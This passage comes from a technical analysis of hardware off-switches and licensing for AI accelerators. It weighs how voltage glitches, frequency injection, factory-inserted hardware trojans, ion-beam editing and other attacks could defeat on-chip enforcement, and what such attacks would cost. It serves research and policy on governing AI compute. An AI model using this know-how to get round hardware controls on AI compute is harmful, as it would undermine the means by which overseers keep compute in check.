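This number greatly overstates the protection, because the owner doesn't have to defeat all the blocks at once. A block's allowance falls only when its logic does some work, so a block that wrongly accepts a license stays unlocked while the owner keeps trying the others. If each glitch reaches every block, the expected number of attempts until all of them have failed at least once is about

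(ln *k* + 0.58)/*p*

which is about 9,800 here. At one attempt a second, the owner needs less than three hours, compared with 17 minutes for a single block. So even with independent failures, 10,000 blocks may multiply the wait by only about ten. The calculation assumes that the owner can retry without restarting the chip, since a restart sets every allowance back to zero.

Petrie's glitch detectors would do the most to prevent this, because he suggests that a block reset its allowance when it detects an attack. Suppose each attempt unlocks a locked block with probability *p*, and triggers a reset that locks an unlocked block again with probability *d*. In the long run, a fraction *p*/(*p* + *d*) of the blocks is unlocked. With *p* = 1/1,000, a poor detector that catches 1% of glitches keeps 91% of the blocks locked, and one that catches half keeps 99.8% locked.

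Another of his countermeasures is random timing, so each glitch hits only the blocks checking a license at that moment. If the check can fall at any of 100 moments, *p* drops to 1/100,000. On its own, that would only lengthen the attack from three hours to about 11 days. Combined with the poor detector, it keeps 99.9% of the blocks locked.

*Oops..! I Glitched It Again!* (Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi, 2023) describes attacks on NXP microcontrollers that required up to four successful voltage glitches in one run. One glitch succeeded in 45% of attempts, the first two together in 2.5%, three in 0.23%, and all four in about three attempts per million. This steep drop is some evidence for requiring many glitches in the same run. But the equipment was fast enough to get all four about once every half day.

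The researchers also found the timing for each fault separately, by watching which protections had failed. A security block could give similar feedback, because the part of the chip it controls starts working once unlocked. Random delays of up to nine clock cycles before each of two targets made hitting both 100 times less likely. However, Saß and colleagues got past one kind of voltage detector by splitting a long glitch into two short ones, and the RP2350's detectors missed some glitches too. If 10,000 identical detectors all miss the same shape of glitch, *d* is zero for every block.

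*SafeLS* (2023) explains that a disturbance in the clock or power can cause the same error in every copy of a circuit, which safety engineers call a common cause failure. According to the paper, the usual remedy is to make the copies differ.

### Other things the blocks share

The power supply may also affect the random numbers. Petrie's blocks get them from ring oscillators, loops of gates that switch back and forth at a slightly irregular rate. Markettos and Moore (2009), in *The Frequency Injection Attack on Ring-Oscillator-Based True Random Number Generators*, added a small ripple to the power supply of a secure microcontroller of a type used in cash machines. The oscillators synchronized with the ripple, which reduced the possible values of a 64-bit random key from 2^64 to about 3,300, and the chip detected no fault.

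Extending the estimate to 128 bits gives roughly 640,000 possible numbers. The main design ties each license to a number rather than to a particular block, so any block that generates the same number will accept it. A hundred chips with 10,000 blocks each would request a million licenses in one round. The owner could save those licenses and reuse them after the authority stopped signing new ones.

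The microcontroller dated from 1995, and forcing a ripple onto a supply that delivers hundreds of watts is probably much harder. More oscillators don't guarantee safety, though. In *Electromagnetic Attacks on Ring Oscillator-Based True Random Number Generator*, a local electromagnetic field strongly affected a generator with fifty oscillators. Petrie would combine several sources of randomness, which helps if the disturbance doesn't reach all of them. Also tying each license to one block's identity would make the saved licenses nearly useless, but every block would then need its own identity.

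Reset and test circuits are shared too, and Petrie's table of attacks covers neither. The allowances start at zero only if a reset signal reaches the blocks at power-on. An attacker who suppressed that signal might leave the allowances at arbitrary values, although a core would still stop as soon as one of its blocks ran out. During manufacturing, testers usually link a chip's storage cells into long chains, through which they can write any value. Anyone who reactivated those chains could write a large allowance into every block. A designer could leave the blocks out of the chains, but would then need another way to test thousands of circuits that can each stop part of the chip.

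Identical blocks also contain identical bugs. Petrie suggests varying the physical layout, which would make the blocks respond differently to a glitch but wouldn't fix any logic bugs. Mixing different kinds of block would work better, provided every core depends on every kind.

More blocks give no protection against a stolen authority key, because the thief can sign a license for each one. Petrie wires the public keys permanently into the circuit so that nobody can swap them, but then the authority can't replace a stolen key either. Requiring several authorities' signatures would reduce the risk. He also suggests different keys for different batches of chips, but with permanent wiring the factory would need a different mask for each batch. ECDSA is a risky choice for a circuit nobody can update, given the undisclosed cryptographic flaws announced in December 2026.

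Redundancy works best against someone who edits the die with a focused ion beam, because each block needs its own edit. At an hour per edit, 10,000 blocks would take one instrument more than a year. If one edit in a hundred damaged the logic beside it, about half the cores would fail. Petrie adds that common ion-beam tools can't resolve the smallest features of current accelerators.

### One hardened processor instead

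The main alternative is a single well-protected processor that enforces the license, as in Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG design. This processor could be a thousand times as large as one security block and still use only a tenth as many transistors as 10,000 blocks. That leaves room for better detectors and stronger cryptography, and the processor can accept updated keys and rules. Ansari prefers this approach for international verification, despite its single point of failure, because it is easier to harden than scattered blocks. He notes that nobody has published how much passing all the chip's traffic through the processor would slow the chip.

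Duplicating the processor can still leave a single point of failure. OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, runs two copies of its processor slightly out of step and raises an alarm if their outputs differ. *SYNFI* (2022) confirmed that the comparison works but found that one additional fault could suppress the alarm. In tests of safety-certified car chips, paired processors did not prevent fault injection, according to InfoconDB's *Automotive microcontrollers. Safety != Security*. Petrie's blocks avoid this weakness because no central circuit has to collect their answers or send out a halt signal.

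For a license that only switches a chip on or off, the blocks seem to resist physical editing better than the central processor does. The central processor is easier to repair after someone finds a bug, and only it could enforce detailed rules about what the chip computes. A chip could require approval from both, but a fault in either would then lock out an honest owner.

### No known prototype

No prototype of Petrie's design is known as of December 2026. Random delays and glitch detectors exist in products such as the Xbox One, but nobody has publicly tested them in thousands of security blocks on one die. In April 2026, Ansari classed hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. In September, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) still described operating licenses on chips as a proposal. The Oxford Martin AI Governance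 Initiative's profile page *James Petrie* lists "building hardware-level off-switches for AI accelerators" among his current projects but mentions no finished device.

The closest published work is a Princeton thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), which presents a tested circuit description of a single kill switch for two simple GPU designs. The switch takes about 1,376 clock cycles to authenticate a command and would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area. But it turns the chip off when a message arrives, so an owner can keep the chip running by blocking the message.

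Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated circuits that slow a GPU by restricting its on-chip memory, in some cases by 80%. A security block could similarly slow a chip instead of stopping it. The paper's threat model assumes that the attacker can't alter the hardware, so the simulations don't test Petrie's main claim.

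## Could a state build the bypass in at the factory?

Petrie's thousands of blocks protect a chip only if the factory made them as designed. Someone editing finished chips has to repeat the work at every block, but a change to the layout file or a mask affects every copy the factory makes. A hidden change of this kind, called a hardware trojan, leaves no marks on the package and could be in the chip before the authority issues its first license.

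A private owner could hardly arrange this. A state could order a company on its territory to do it, or recruit an employee.

### Where a change can enter

A chip's designers write its logic in a specialized programming language and add blocks bought from other firms. Design tools turn this description into gates, place and wire them, and produce a layout file, a drawing of every shape on every layer. The foundry uses this file to make masks, the stencils for printing each layer, and fabricates the wafers. A packaging plant then joins the finished dies to their memory. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) points out that different teams usually handle these steps, and that a rogue engineer at any step could make a malicious change.

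A circuit block bought from another company can hide a large trojan, because the buyer may never examine its logic closely. A corrupted design tool could add one to every chip it processes. An attacker can swap gates or use empty space at the mask stage, or alter the silicon itself during fabrication. A packaging plant could add a small extra die or leave out a separate security chip.

The table shows who handles each stage for Nvidia's current accelerators, and which governments could most easily give those firms orders.

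| Stage | Main firms | Governments with the easiest access |
|---|---|---|
| Bought-in design blocks | Specialist suppliers, many of them American or British | United States, United Kingdom |
| Design tools | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | United States |
| Logic design and layout | Nvidia | United States |
| Masks and fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan, and the United States for wafers made in Arizona |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
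| Packaging | TSMC and its partners | Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan, Mexico, United States |

China has no such authority over most of these firms, but it could recruit an insider or break into a network. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) argues that one foundry employee with access to the design files, or one intruder in the system that receives them, could swap a few gates, and that the change would go unnoticed in normal production. China also has access to most stages of the supply chain for the accelerators that Huawei designs and the Chinese foundry SMIC makes. A treaty that covered those chips would require other governments to trust Chinese factories.

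The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, but these machines print whatever is on the mask, so they are poorly suited to hiding a change to one circuit. Ansari expects chip manufacturing to become less concentrated, which would give more states their own factories in which to build a bypass.

### Unlocking, sabotage and leaked keys

A state that wants more computing power than its licenses allow could build in a trojan that unlocks its own chips. If the same design goes to other countries, the trojan needs a secret trigger, or other owners would find that their chips also run without licenses. The state can easily set off the trigger because it has the chips and can feed them any data.

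A trojan meant to sabotage a rival's chips is harder to trigger, because the rival has the chips. The signal has to come from outside, but it could arrive in the license file that every chip regularly reads from the authority. The trojan could stop the chip or cause occasional arithmetic errors that spoil training runs and look like ordinary faults.

A third kind of trojan leaks keys, such as a chip's attestation key, or makes them easy to guess. It may need no trigger, because it does nothing visible and only its maker knows the weakness.

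### Confirmed and alleged cases

States have tampered with hardware before it reached buyers. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The company went on selling governments machines whose encryption the two agencies could break. An NSA document published in 2014 described staff intercepting network equipment in transit, adding implants and sending it on to the customer. Neither case is known to have involved a hidden change to the circuits on a chip.

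*Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) said that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice, and no confirmed case in a commercial chip has become publicly known since. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server boards made for the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. China's 2025 complaint about Nvidia's H20 also came without technical evidence. Knowledge of trojans in silicon therefore comes from researchers who designed their own. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak reassurance, because a well-made trojan would be hard to find.

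### A random number generator with altered doping

Chipmakers dope silicon by adding traces of other elements, so that a region carries current through either extra electrons (n-type) or gaps where electrons are missing (p-type). Becker and colleagues swapped the two types in parts of a few transistors. An inverter, a gate that should turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, then always outputs 1, because one altered transistor permanently connects the output to the supply voltage and its partner never conducts. The wires and the shapes of the transistors stay the same.

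They applied this to a random number generator based on Intel's published design for its Ivy Bridge processors. The generator produces each 128-bit number *r* by encrypting one secret value with another:

*r* = AES(*K*, *c*)

*K* and *c* are each 128 bits long, and the generator keeps refreshing them from a source of physical noise. The trojan fixes all of *K*, and all but *n* bits of *c*, at values its maker chose. The output still looks random to other people, because AES scrambles even tiny differences in its input, but the maker knows that only 2^*n* outputs are possible. With *n* = 32 that is about 4.3 billion, which a computer testing a billion a second can try in about four seconds.

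The numbers still passed NIST's statistical tests at *n* = 32. The trojan fixes the values of 224 storage cells (128 for *K* and 96 for *c*) by altering 4 of the 32 transistors in each. It changes 896 transistors in total and adds none.

Intel's design also tests itself at every start by running the generator on a known input and comparing a 32-bit checksum of the output with a stored value. The trojan's maker can try different constants in simulation until the checksum matches, which takes a few billion tries. Intel had left out the usual test ports so that attackers couldn't misuse them, which made this self-test the only functional check on the finished circuit.

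Becker and colleagues also altered two gates in an encryption circuit designed to prevent anyone from learning its key by measuring its power use. The circuit still computed correctly but drew extra power for certain data, and someone who knew the pattern could recover the key from power measurements. Standard power attacks worked no better than before, so an evaluator who tried only those would not have detected the change.

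All of these results come from simulation. Nobody fabricated the altered circuits, and the generator was a reconstruction, not Intel's own.

In Petrie's main design, a weak generator would let an owner save licenses and reuse them, as the power-supply ripple in the previous section might. Suppose a trojan left only 32 unpredictable bits in each block and used the same constants in every block. An owner of 1,000 chips, with 10,000 blocks each and two licenses per block per day, would collect 7.3 billion licenses in a year, covering about 82% of the 4.3 billion possible numbers.

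But Petrie's blocks are too small to contain an AES stage that would disguise the fixed bits. If a block sends its raw random bits to the authority, the authority will see that 96 of the 128 never change. Metzger (2013) drew a similar lesson in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, a mailing-list reply to the original paper, and called on chip companies to provide access to their generators' raw output.

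### A trigger that charges up

Doping changes alone make poor triggers, because they can only alter gates that are already there. A trojan without a trigger is always active, so ordinary testing is more likely to expose it. Yang and colleagues used a capacitor as the trigger. Each time a chosen wire changes value, a little charge flows into the capacitor. The charge leaks away if the wire changes rarely, but many changes in quick succession push the voltage past a threshold, and the trojan then forces one stored bit to a value its maker chose.

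The researchers built this into an open-source processor and had it manufactured on a 65-nanometer process. They connected the trigger to a wire that signals a rare arithmetic error, and set it to flip the bit that separates ordinary programs from the operating system. A program with no special rights could flip the bit by causing the error repeatedly, which gave it full control of the processor. The attack worked on all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. Five ordinary benchmark programs never triggered it.

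In separate measurements, the triggers fired after the wire switched about 7 to 14 times on average. They reset within a few microseconds when the switching stopped.

The trigger is about the size of one or two ordinary logic cells, the small standard circuits that designers use to build a chip. A digital counter that did the same job needed 91 cells. Finding space for the trigger is easy, because logic cells typically fill only 60% to 70% of a layout. In simulation the trigger drew at most half a microwatt, while the real processor drew more than 16 milliwatts when running programs, over 30,000 times as much. A tester measuring the chip's total power would therefore not notice it.

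On an accelerator, the trojan could target the bit that records whether a license is valid. A locked accelerator runs no programs, so the trigger would have to respond to something the chip still does, such as reading license files. The owner might set it off with a specially made invalid file. Yang and colleagues expect a trojan like theirs to be easier to hide in a more complex processor but harder to control, because such processors contain several copies of each unit. An accelerator has many more copies. The 65-nanometer process was probably not unusually favorable to the trojan, because its thin insulation leaks more charge than that of older processes, and the newest processes use materials that leak less.

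Petrie's blocks would be less effective against a foundry than against someone with an ion beam. If the layout file stores the block once and repeats it 10,000 times, one edit to the file changes every copy. Varying the blocks' layouts, as Petrie suggests, would require more edits, but the attacker would still make them only once for the whole production run.

### Looking for changes under a microscope

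An inspector can take a chip apart, photograph its circuits with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the layout file. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well this works on four chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). They removed silicon from the back of each chip until they reached the lowest layer, which contains the logic cells, then used software to compare each cell with the corresponding one in the layout file.

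Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the researchers had designed the chips but could not add trojans to finished silicon, so one of them altered the layout files instead. The others searched for mismatches between the files and the chips without knowing what or where they were. Each chip had ten mismatches, four imitating an added cell and six a replaced one.

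| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area (square millimeters) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Changes found | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

The three missed changes were all replaced cells. Dirt caused some of the false alarms, because on the 28-nanometer chip a single speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells. The researchers expect a clean room, better microscopes and machine learning to improve the results.

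Finding 37 of 40 is a good result, but these chips were tiny. The H100's die covers 814 square millimeters. At the 28-nanometer chip's rate, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or three and a half years, to image it, and the software would raise about 300,000 false alarms. The H100's features are also much smaller. An inspector could save most of the imaging time by covering only the license circuits and their surroundings, but would miss a trojan placed elsewhere, such as in the wiring that carries the halt signal.

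The altered cells in this test were also chosen at random, whereas a real attacker would pick ones that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images to count the pairs that do. They described each type of cell by the positions of its vias, the vertical connections that show up as bright dots, and averaged up to 50 examples of each type to remove noise. Their method found all 40 of the original changes. But the 28-nanometer chip had five pairs of cells with different functions and identical dots, and the 90- and 40-nanometer chips had one pair each. Sharper images would not help tell these cells apart by their dots. Most of the pairs were opposites, such as a gate that passes a signal on and one that inverts it.

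The researchers swapped two such cells in the layout of a small 28-nanometer processor and three in a 65-nanometer version. In simulation, every program then ran with full privileges. They did not have the chips made. Because the trojan had no trigger and was always active, a simple test of the processor's privileges would expose it.

Designers can remedy this by avoiding the nine cell types that make up the five pairs, so that any replacement looks different from what the file shows. In the researchers' 28-nanometer processor, this increased the area by only 0.013% and the power by only 0.022%.

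The remedy doesn't detect altered doping, which these images don't show. Yang and colleagues cite later work that made doping changes visible, at an estimated 16 times the cost of an inspection that stops at the metal wiring. All of this assumes that the layout file contains no trojan. If the United States ordered Nvidia to put one in the design, the chip would still match the file.

### Imaging chips closer to current accelerators

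The newest process in the Puschner test was 28 nanometers, several generations behind those used for current accelerators. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common on newer processes, but they had only one 28-nanometer chip to judge from.

X-rays can image newer chips without stripping the layers one by one. In 2020 *LamNI* described an instrument that had imaged a region of a 16-nanometer chip about 50 micrometers across and 8 deep, at a resolution of 18.9 nanometers. In 2024 researchers used the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron (a building-sized X-ray source), to image part of a commercial 7-nanometer chip at a resolution of 4 nanometers, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. Fine detail is harder to image with smaller sources because the number of X-ray photons needed rises with the inverse fourth power of the resolution, so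 detail twice as fine takes 16 times as many photons, as *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* explains.

According to Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*, the 2024 image took 40 hours of data collection, which could in theory fall to one. At the published rate, 40 hours covers a cube about 5 micrometers on a side, which holds about 2,500 transistors at a density of 100 million per square millimeter. One of Petrie's 40,000-transistor blocks would take 16 such scans, or nearly four weeks, and 16 hours if the speed-up works. Imaging all 80 billion transistors of an H100 this way is not feasible.

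Researchers can now see individual features of the newest transistors, so the main limit is how much of a chip they can image. We know of no published test on a chip at 7 nanometers or below that, like Puschner's, planted changes and counted how many were missed.

### How many chips to inspect

Electron-microscope inspection destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If a fraction *f* of the chips contain a trojan, and an inspector recognizes an altered chip with probability *d*, then *n* random inspections all miss the trojan with probability

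(1 − *f*·*d*)^*n*

The table shows how many inspections give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip.

| Chance of recognizing an altered chip (*d*) | Every chip altered (*f* = 1) | One chip in 100 altered (*f* = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 332 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 598 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | About 300,000 |
| 0 | Never | Never |

With a good method, a trojan in every chip is easy to catch because any chip will do as a sample. At $30,000 each, two chips cost $60,000 and 332 cost about $10 million, excluding laboratory time. If every chip has the same trojan, inspectors can also have a hundred laboratories each image a different part of the die, which cuts the time for an H100-sized die from three and a half years to less than two weeks. If only a few chips are altered, this approach can miss the trojan, because the laboratory imaging the relevant part may have a clean chip.

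An attacker would therefore prefer to alter few chips, but a mask prints the same pattern on every wafer. To alter only some, the foundry needs at least one extra mask, and it must keep the altered wafers separate and make sure their chips reach the right customer. Inspectors can make this harder by choosing chips at random after delivery.

Where inspectors take the sample also matters. Suppose a state puts 10,000 altered chips in its own data center and a million chips of that model exist worldwide. Then *f* is 1% worldwide but 100% in that building, so inspecting two chips there is about as likely to reveal the alteration as inspecting hundreds drawn from the worldwide supply. A state that fears sabotage can check more easily because it doesn't need anyone's permission to sample the chips it has bought.

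None of this helps if *d* is close to zero, as it would be for a doping change under an ordinary electron microscope. As with seals, repeated inspections can also all fail for the same reason. If there is an even chance that the method can't show this kind of change, a thousand inspections of fully altered chips still have only about a 50% chance of finding it.

### Open designs and tighter layouts

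Publishing the design is the main defense against a trojan that the designer puts in, because it lets outsiders look for one. Petrie and Aarne note that spreading the enforcement circuits throughout the accelerator makes them harder to disable but also harder to audit, since most of the chip is proprietary. They suggest keeping their open enforcement processor in its own part of the chip.

An open design also shows a foundry exactly which bit to attack, but this probably adds little risk. Yang and colleagues explain that a foundry can use standard checking tools to convert a layout back into a list of gates, then find its target by simulation.

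Dorschel and colleagues recommend cryptographic protection for layout files, strict access controls and logs of every change. These measures would stop an intruder or a lone employee, but not a foundry acting on its government's orders.

Designers can also fill the empty space in a layout with working logic, so that a foundry has no room to add anything. Yang and colleagues doubt that this would stop a trojan the size of one cell, because the attacker could replace any spare buffer, and filling every gap leaves too little room for wiring. *T-TER* (2019) proposes defending against the same trojan with tamper-evident routing, which arranges the wires around sensitive signals so that a new connection would noticeably disturb those wires.

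Electrical tests are cheaper than imaging. They usually compare a chip's power use or timing with that of a "golden chip" known to be clean. But doping trojans make it very hard to verify that the golden chip is clean. One early method could detect only trojans that made up at least 0.01% of the circuit, and the charge-up trigger is about a tenth that size.

### Split manufacturing

In split manufacturing, one foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wiring, and a second, trusted foundry adds the rest of the wiring. The first foundry doesn't know how the gates connect, so it can't easily tell which ones check the license.

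Yang and colleagues cite research that recovered up to 96% of the connections hidden from the untrusted foundry, because layout tools place related gates near each other in predictable ways. Their own trojan attacks a storage cell, which the untrusted foundry would still make. Moving nearly all the wiring to the trusted foundry might stop the attack, but that foundry would then need equipment almost as advanced as the untrusted one's, and in 2016 nobody had demonstrated a chip made this way. The parties to a licensing treaty would also have to agree on which country's foundry to trust.

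### Reprogrammable logic

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. In *nasty attack vector to consider*, a post to the mailing list of the open hardware project Cryptech, Johansson (2014) quotes the argument for using FPGAs, which is that the manufacturer doesn't know where to put a trojan because it can't predict what each part of the chip will do. Johansson replies that it would be nice to be able to check the output of the tools that arrange the circuits, since a corrupted tool could insert a trojan.

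FPGAs are too slow and bulky to replace an accelerator's matrix circuits, but a license check is small enough to fit on one. The authority could also rearrange the circuit from time to time. However, some parts of an FPGA are fixed, including the circuit that loads and checks the user's design. A trojan there could accept a design without the license check, which would make removing the check as easy as replacing firmware. The "run" signal also leaves through a fixed output, whose location the manufacturer can predict.

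### Processors from rival makers

Rival states that don't trust any one manufacturer could each supply a processor, and the accelerator would run only when at least *m* of the *n* processors approve the license. A state would then need trojans in *m* processors to unlock the chip, and in *n* − *m* + 1 to block a valid license. With three processors and a threshold of two, it needs trojans in two of them to do either. A threshold of three would make unlocking harder but would let any one maker shut down every chip.

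If each processor independently has a 5% chance of containing a trojan that approves invalid licenses, the probability that at least two of the three contain one is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The risks are independent only if the processors have different designs, tools and foundries. Processors from three brands may still come from the same TSMC plant. But a license-checking processor doesn't need advanced manufacturing, so each state could probably make its own in an older factory at home.

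Like any design with a separate security chip, this one still relies on the accelerator's own die to check the processors' signatures, count their votes and stop the matrix circuits if there are too few votes. One company designs that die and one foundry makes it, so a trojan inserted in the vote counter at either one would let the accelerator run regardless of how the three processors voted.

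## What would it cost to unlock one chip, or ten thousand?

A factory can print a trojan onto every wafer for almost nothing per chip. Attackers without a factory first pay to find a method that works, and may then pay again for each chip they use it on. The cost is roughly

total cost = *F* + *n* · (*c* + *p* · *V*)

where

- *F* is the cost of the research;
- *n* is the number of chips treated;
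- *c* is the labor and equipment for each chip;
- *p* is the chance that the treatment ruins a chip;
- *V* is the cost of replacing one.

Suppose an owner spends $50 million on research and $1,000 on each chip, and has a 10% chance of ruining each $30,000 chip, for an expected loss of $3,000 per chip. Treating 10,000 chips then costs $50 million + 10,000 × ($1,000 + $3,000), or $90 million. That is $9,000 per chip treated, or $10,000 for each of the 9,000 expected to still work.

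In this example, the ruined chips cost three times as much as the labor and equipment. If half the chips were ruined, each working chip would cost the owner one ruined chip plus $2,000 of work, which is more than the price of a new chip.

The formula leaves out the value that chips lose while they are locked. A $30,000 chip with a useful life of five years loses about $500 of its value a month, so 10,000 locked chips would lose $120 million during two years of research. An owner who plans to cheat can avoid most of this loss by experimenting on a few dozen chips and buying the rest once the method works, but an owner whose licenses stop without warning can't, because they have already bought the chips.

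### When one break works on every chip

In a class break, each extra chip costs almost nothing to unlock. The table compares editing each chip, at the costs above, with a firmware exploit that also costs $50 million to find but nothing to copy.

| Chips | Editing, cost per chip | Firmware exploit, cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,004,000 | $50,000,000 |
| 100 | $504,000 | $500,000 |
| 10,000 | $9,000 | $5,000 |
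| 1,000,000 | $4,050 | $50 |

If unlocking a chip recovers its full $30,000 value, the exploit breaks even at about 1,700 chips and editing at about 1,900. A cost of $4,000 per chip therefore does little to deter anyone. The research cost deters small owners, but large owners can spread it over so many chips that only a per-chip cost close to the chip's value would stop them.

Someone who finds an exploit can also sell it to other chip owners, so the amount worth spending on the search depends on how many chips share the flaw. If a million chips share it, a $1 billion search comes to $1,000 per chip. Similarly, car thefts rose noticeably after people reverse-engineered remote keys.

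O'Gara and colleagues suggest that design diversity and planned obsolescence could reduce the risk of a serious attack. If an owner's 10,000 chips came in four designs with no shared flaws, the owner would need four exploits to unlock them all, and the cost per chip would rise from $5,000 to $20,000. But the chipmaker would have to design and test four license checks. Planned obsolescence reduces the reward for an attack, because an unlocked chip is worth less if it soon becomes outdated, but honest owners would also have to replace their chips sooner.

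### The price of one ion-beam edit

One of the few public estimates of the cost per chip comes from Jonathan Happel, who posts on the forum LessWrong as jonathan h. He thinks one edit to a chip's circuits with a focused ion beam (FIB) probably costs less than $1,000. University laboratories rent out these machines for $100 to $350 an hour, and he allows less than an hour for the edit, plus about a day to prepare a single chip. He took the preparation time from IOActive's work on the RP2350 microcontroller.

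Happel's company, TamperSec, is developing enclosures that would prevent such edits, so he has a commercial reason to describe them as cheap. His figure also looks a little low for a single chip. One university charges $165 an hour for its staff to do the work, so an eight-hour day of preparation would cost $1,320, not including beam time.

Editing chips with an ion beam looks more reasonable for a large operation. Preparing 10,000 chips at a day each would take about 45 person-years, or roughly $450 per chip if each technician costs $100,000 a year. If each edit takes less than an hour, two machines could do all the editing in a year or so. *CHERI under Fault Injection* estimates that using an ion beam to cause faults costs over $100,000 and calls it impractical for most attacks that need repeated attempts. The two estimates are compatible because an owner with thousands of chips can spread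 the price of a machine over all of them.

Happel wrongly places the H100 on TSMC's 3-nanometer process, with the closest wires 24 nanometers apart from center to center. He got his figure for the smallest features from an AI chatbot. TSMC makes the H100 on a variant of its 5-nanometer process, where the spacing is closer to 30 nanometers. The H100 should therefore be slightly easier to edit than he assumed, and his figures fit Rubin better.

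Happel and Petrie also disagree about what the tools can do. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie argues that processes below 7 nanometers have features too small for most common ion-beam tools, which use gallium. Happel says gallium beams can make edits down to about 7 nanometers, and helium beams down to 1 or 2. Part of the disagreement may come from the names of the processes, since a "5-nanometer" chip has no wires that narrow. But the smallest change a beam can make reliably at the bottom of a deep hole may be larger than the smallest spot it can form.

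Helium machines cost three to five times as much as gallium ones, according to Happel. If rental prices rose in proportion, an hour would cost between $300 and $1,750, and his $1,000 estimate could be too low.

The estimate covers one edit and excludes the cost of finding out which wires to change. A chip with Petrie's 10,000 security blocks might need an edit for nearly every block. At up to an hour per edit, beam rental would cost $1 million to $3.5 million. The rental alone would match the price of a $30,000 chip after about 90 to 300 edits. A few hundred well-placed blocks might therefore make editing unprofitable, though glitches and bugs could still defeat many blocks at once.

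Happel said that he was mentoring a project to estimate the costs of specific attacks more accurately, and that he expected results within two or three months. No published version is known.

### Measured figures and guesses

Researchers often report what their attack equipment cost, but this is usually a small part of the total. Liu and colleagues note that the first laser fault attack, in 2002, used a $30 second-hand flashgun and an $8 laser pointer. Salaries are a larger expense. Markus Gaasedelen spent about two years breaking the Xbox One with an attack that uses a few cheap parts. At an assumed salary of $200,000 a year, that work would cost about $400,000.

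| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Memory interposer for Battering RAM | About $50 | Measured by the researchers who built it |
| Ion-beam rental | $100 to $350 an hour | Prices charged by university laboratories |
| Preparing one chip for the beam | One day | Measured on a 40-nanometer microcontroller |
| Beam time for one edit | Under an hour | Happel's estimate |
| Accelerators ruined by editing | 10% | Guess |
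| Research needed to find a working edit | $50 million | Guess |
| Budget of a secret private project | $1 billion | Petrie's design target |

The $90 million example includes $50 million for research and $30 million for ruined chips, and both figures are guesses. Published prices support the remaining $10 million, but only indirectly. If the research cost $500 million instead, unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $540 million, more than the $300 million they are worth.

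### What different attackers could afford

Ansari divides attackers into three tiers by what they can realistically do. The table adds resource estimates from Petrie's work and from Petrie and Aarne, who group attackers a little differently.

| | Companies avoiding regulation | Well-funded private groups in permissive countries | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely methods | Weak firmware, bugs in the license check, disguised workloads | Voltage glitches, measurements of power use or emissions | Ion-beam editing, probing, reverse engineering, tampering at the factory |
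| Resources | A few trusted employees | Up to $1 billion | Hundreds of people in secret, thousands in the open |
| Ansari's standard for the defense | Cheating costs more than complying | Cheating costs more than complying | Inspectors can detect the attack |

In the example above, treating 10,000 chips costs $40 million once the research is done, which is not much compared with the $300 million the chips are worth. This suggests that a state could afford to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one, which Ansari calls economically implausible even for a state, without giving figures. He would be right if each chip needed hundreds of edits, or if most chips didn't survive.

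Petrie's $1 billion target is also demanding. Spread over 10,000 chips, it comes to $100,000 each, more than three times the assumed price. An attacker would spend that much only to unlock a larger number of chips, or if it couldn't buy usable ones at any reasonable price. Petrie doesn't explain how he chose the figure.

A state that openly broke a treaty could assign thousands of technical experts to the search, according to Petrie and Aarne. A thousand experts at $300,000 each would cost $300 million a year. That is too much to spend on recovering 10,000 chips, but it could make sense for 100,000 chips worth $3 billion. Petrie and Aarne say that how feasible it is to scale up a hardware attack depends on its success rate, the availability of equipment, and the time and cost per chip, but they don't estimate any of these.

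The two reports that introduced offline licensing in 2024 don't estimate the cost of an attack either. The RAND report by Kulp and colleagues found that the H100's existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", as quoted by Ansari. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also warned that chipmakers don't usually design these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate protection.

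Even one of the simpler secrets on a chip might be hard to steal. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Petrie says the key that Nvidia uses for attestation is on the die and is "very small and difficult to remove". The article adds that the need for specialized tools may not deter a motivated attacker.

### Scoring an attack by effort

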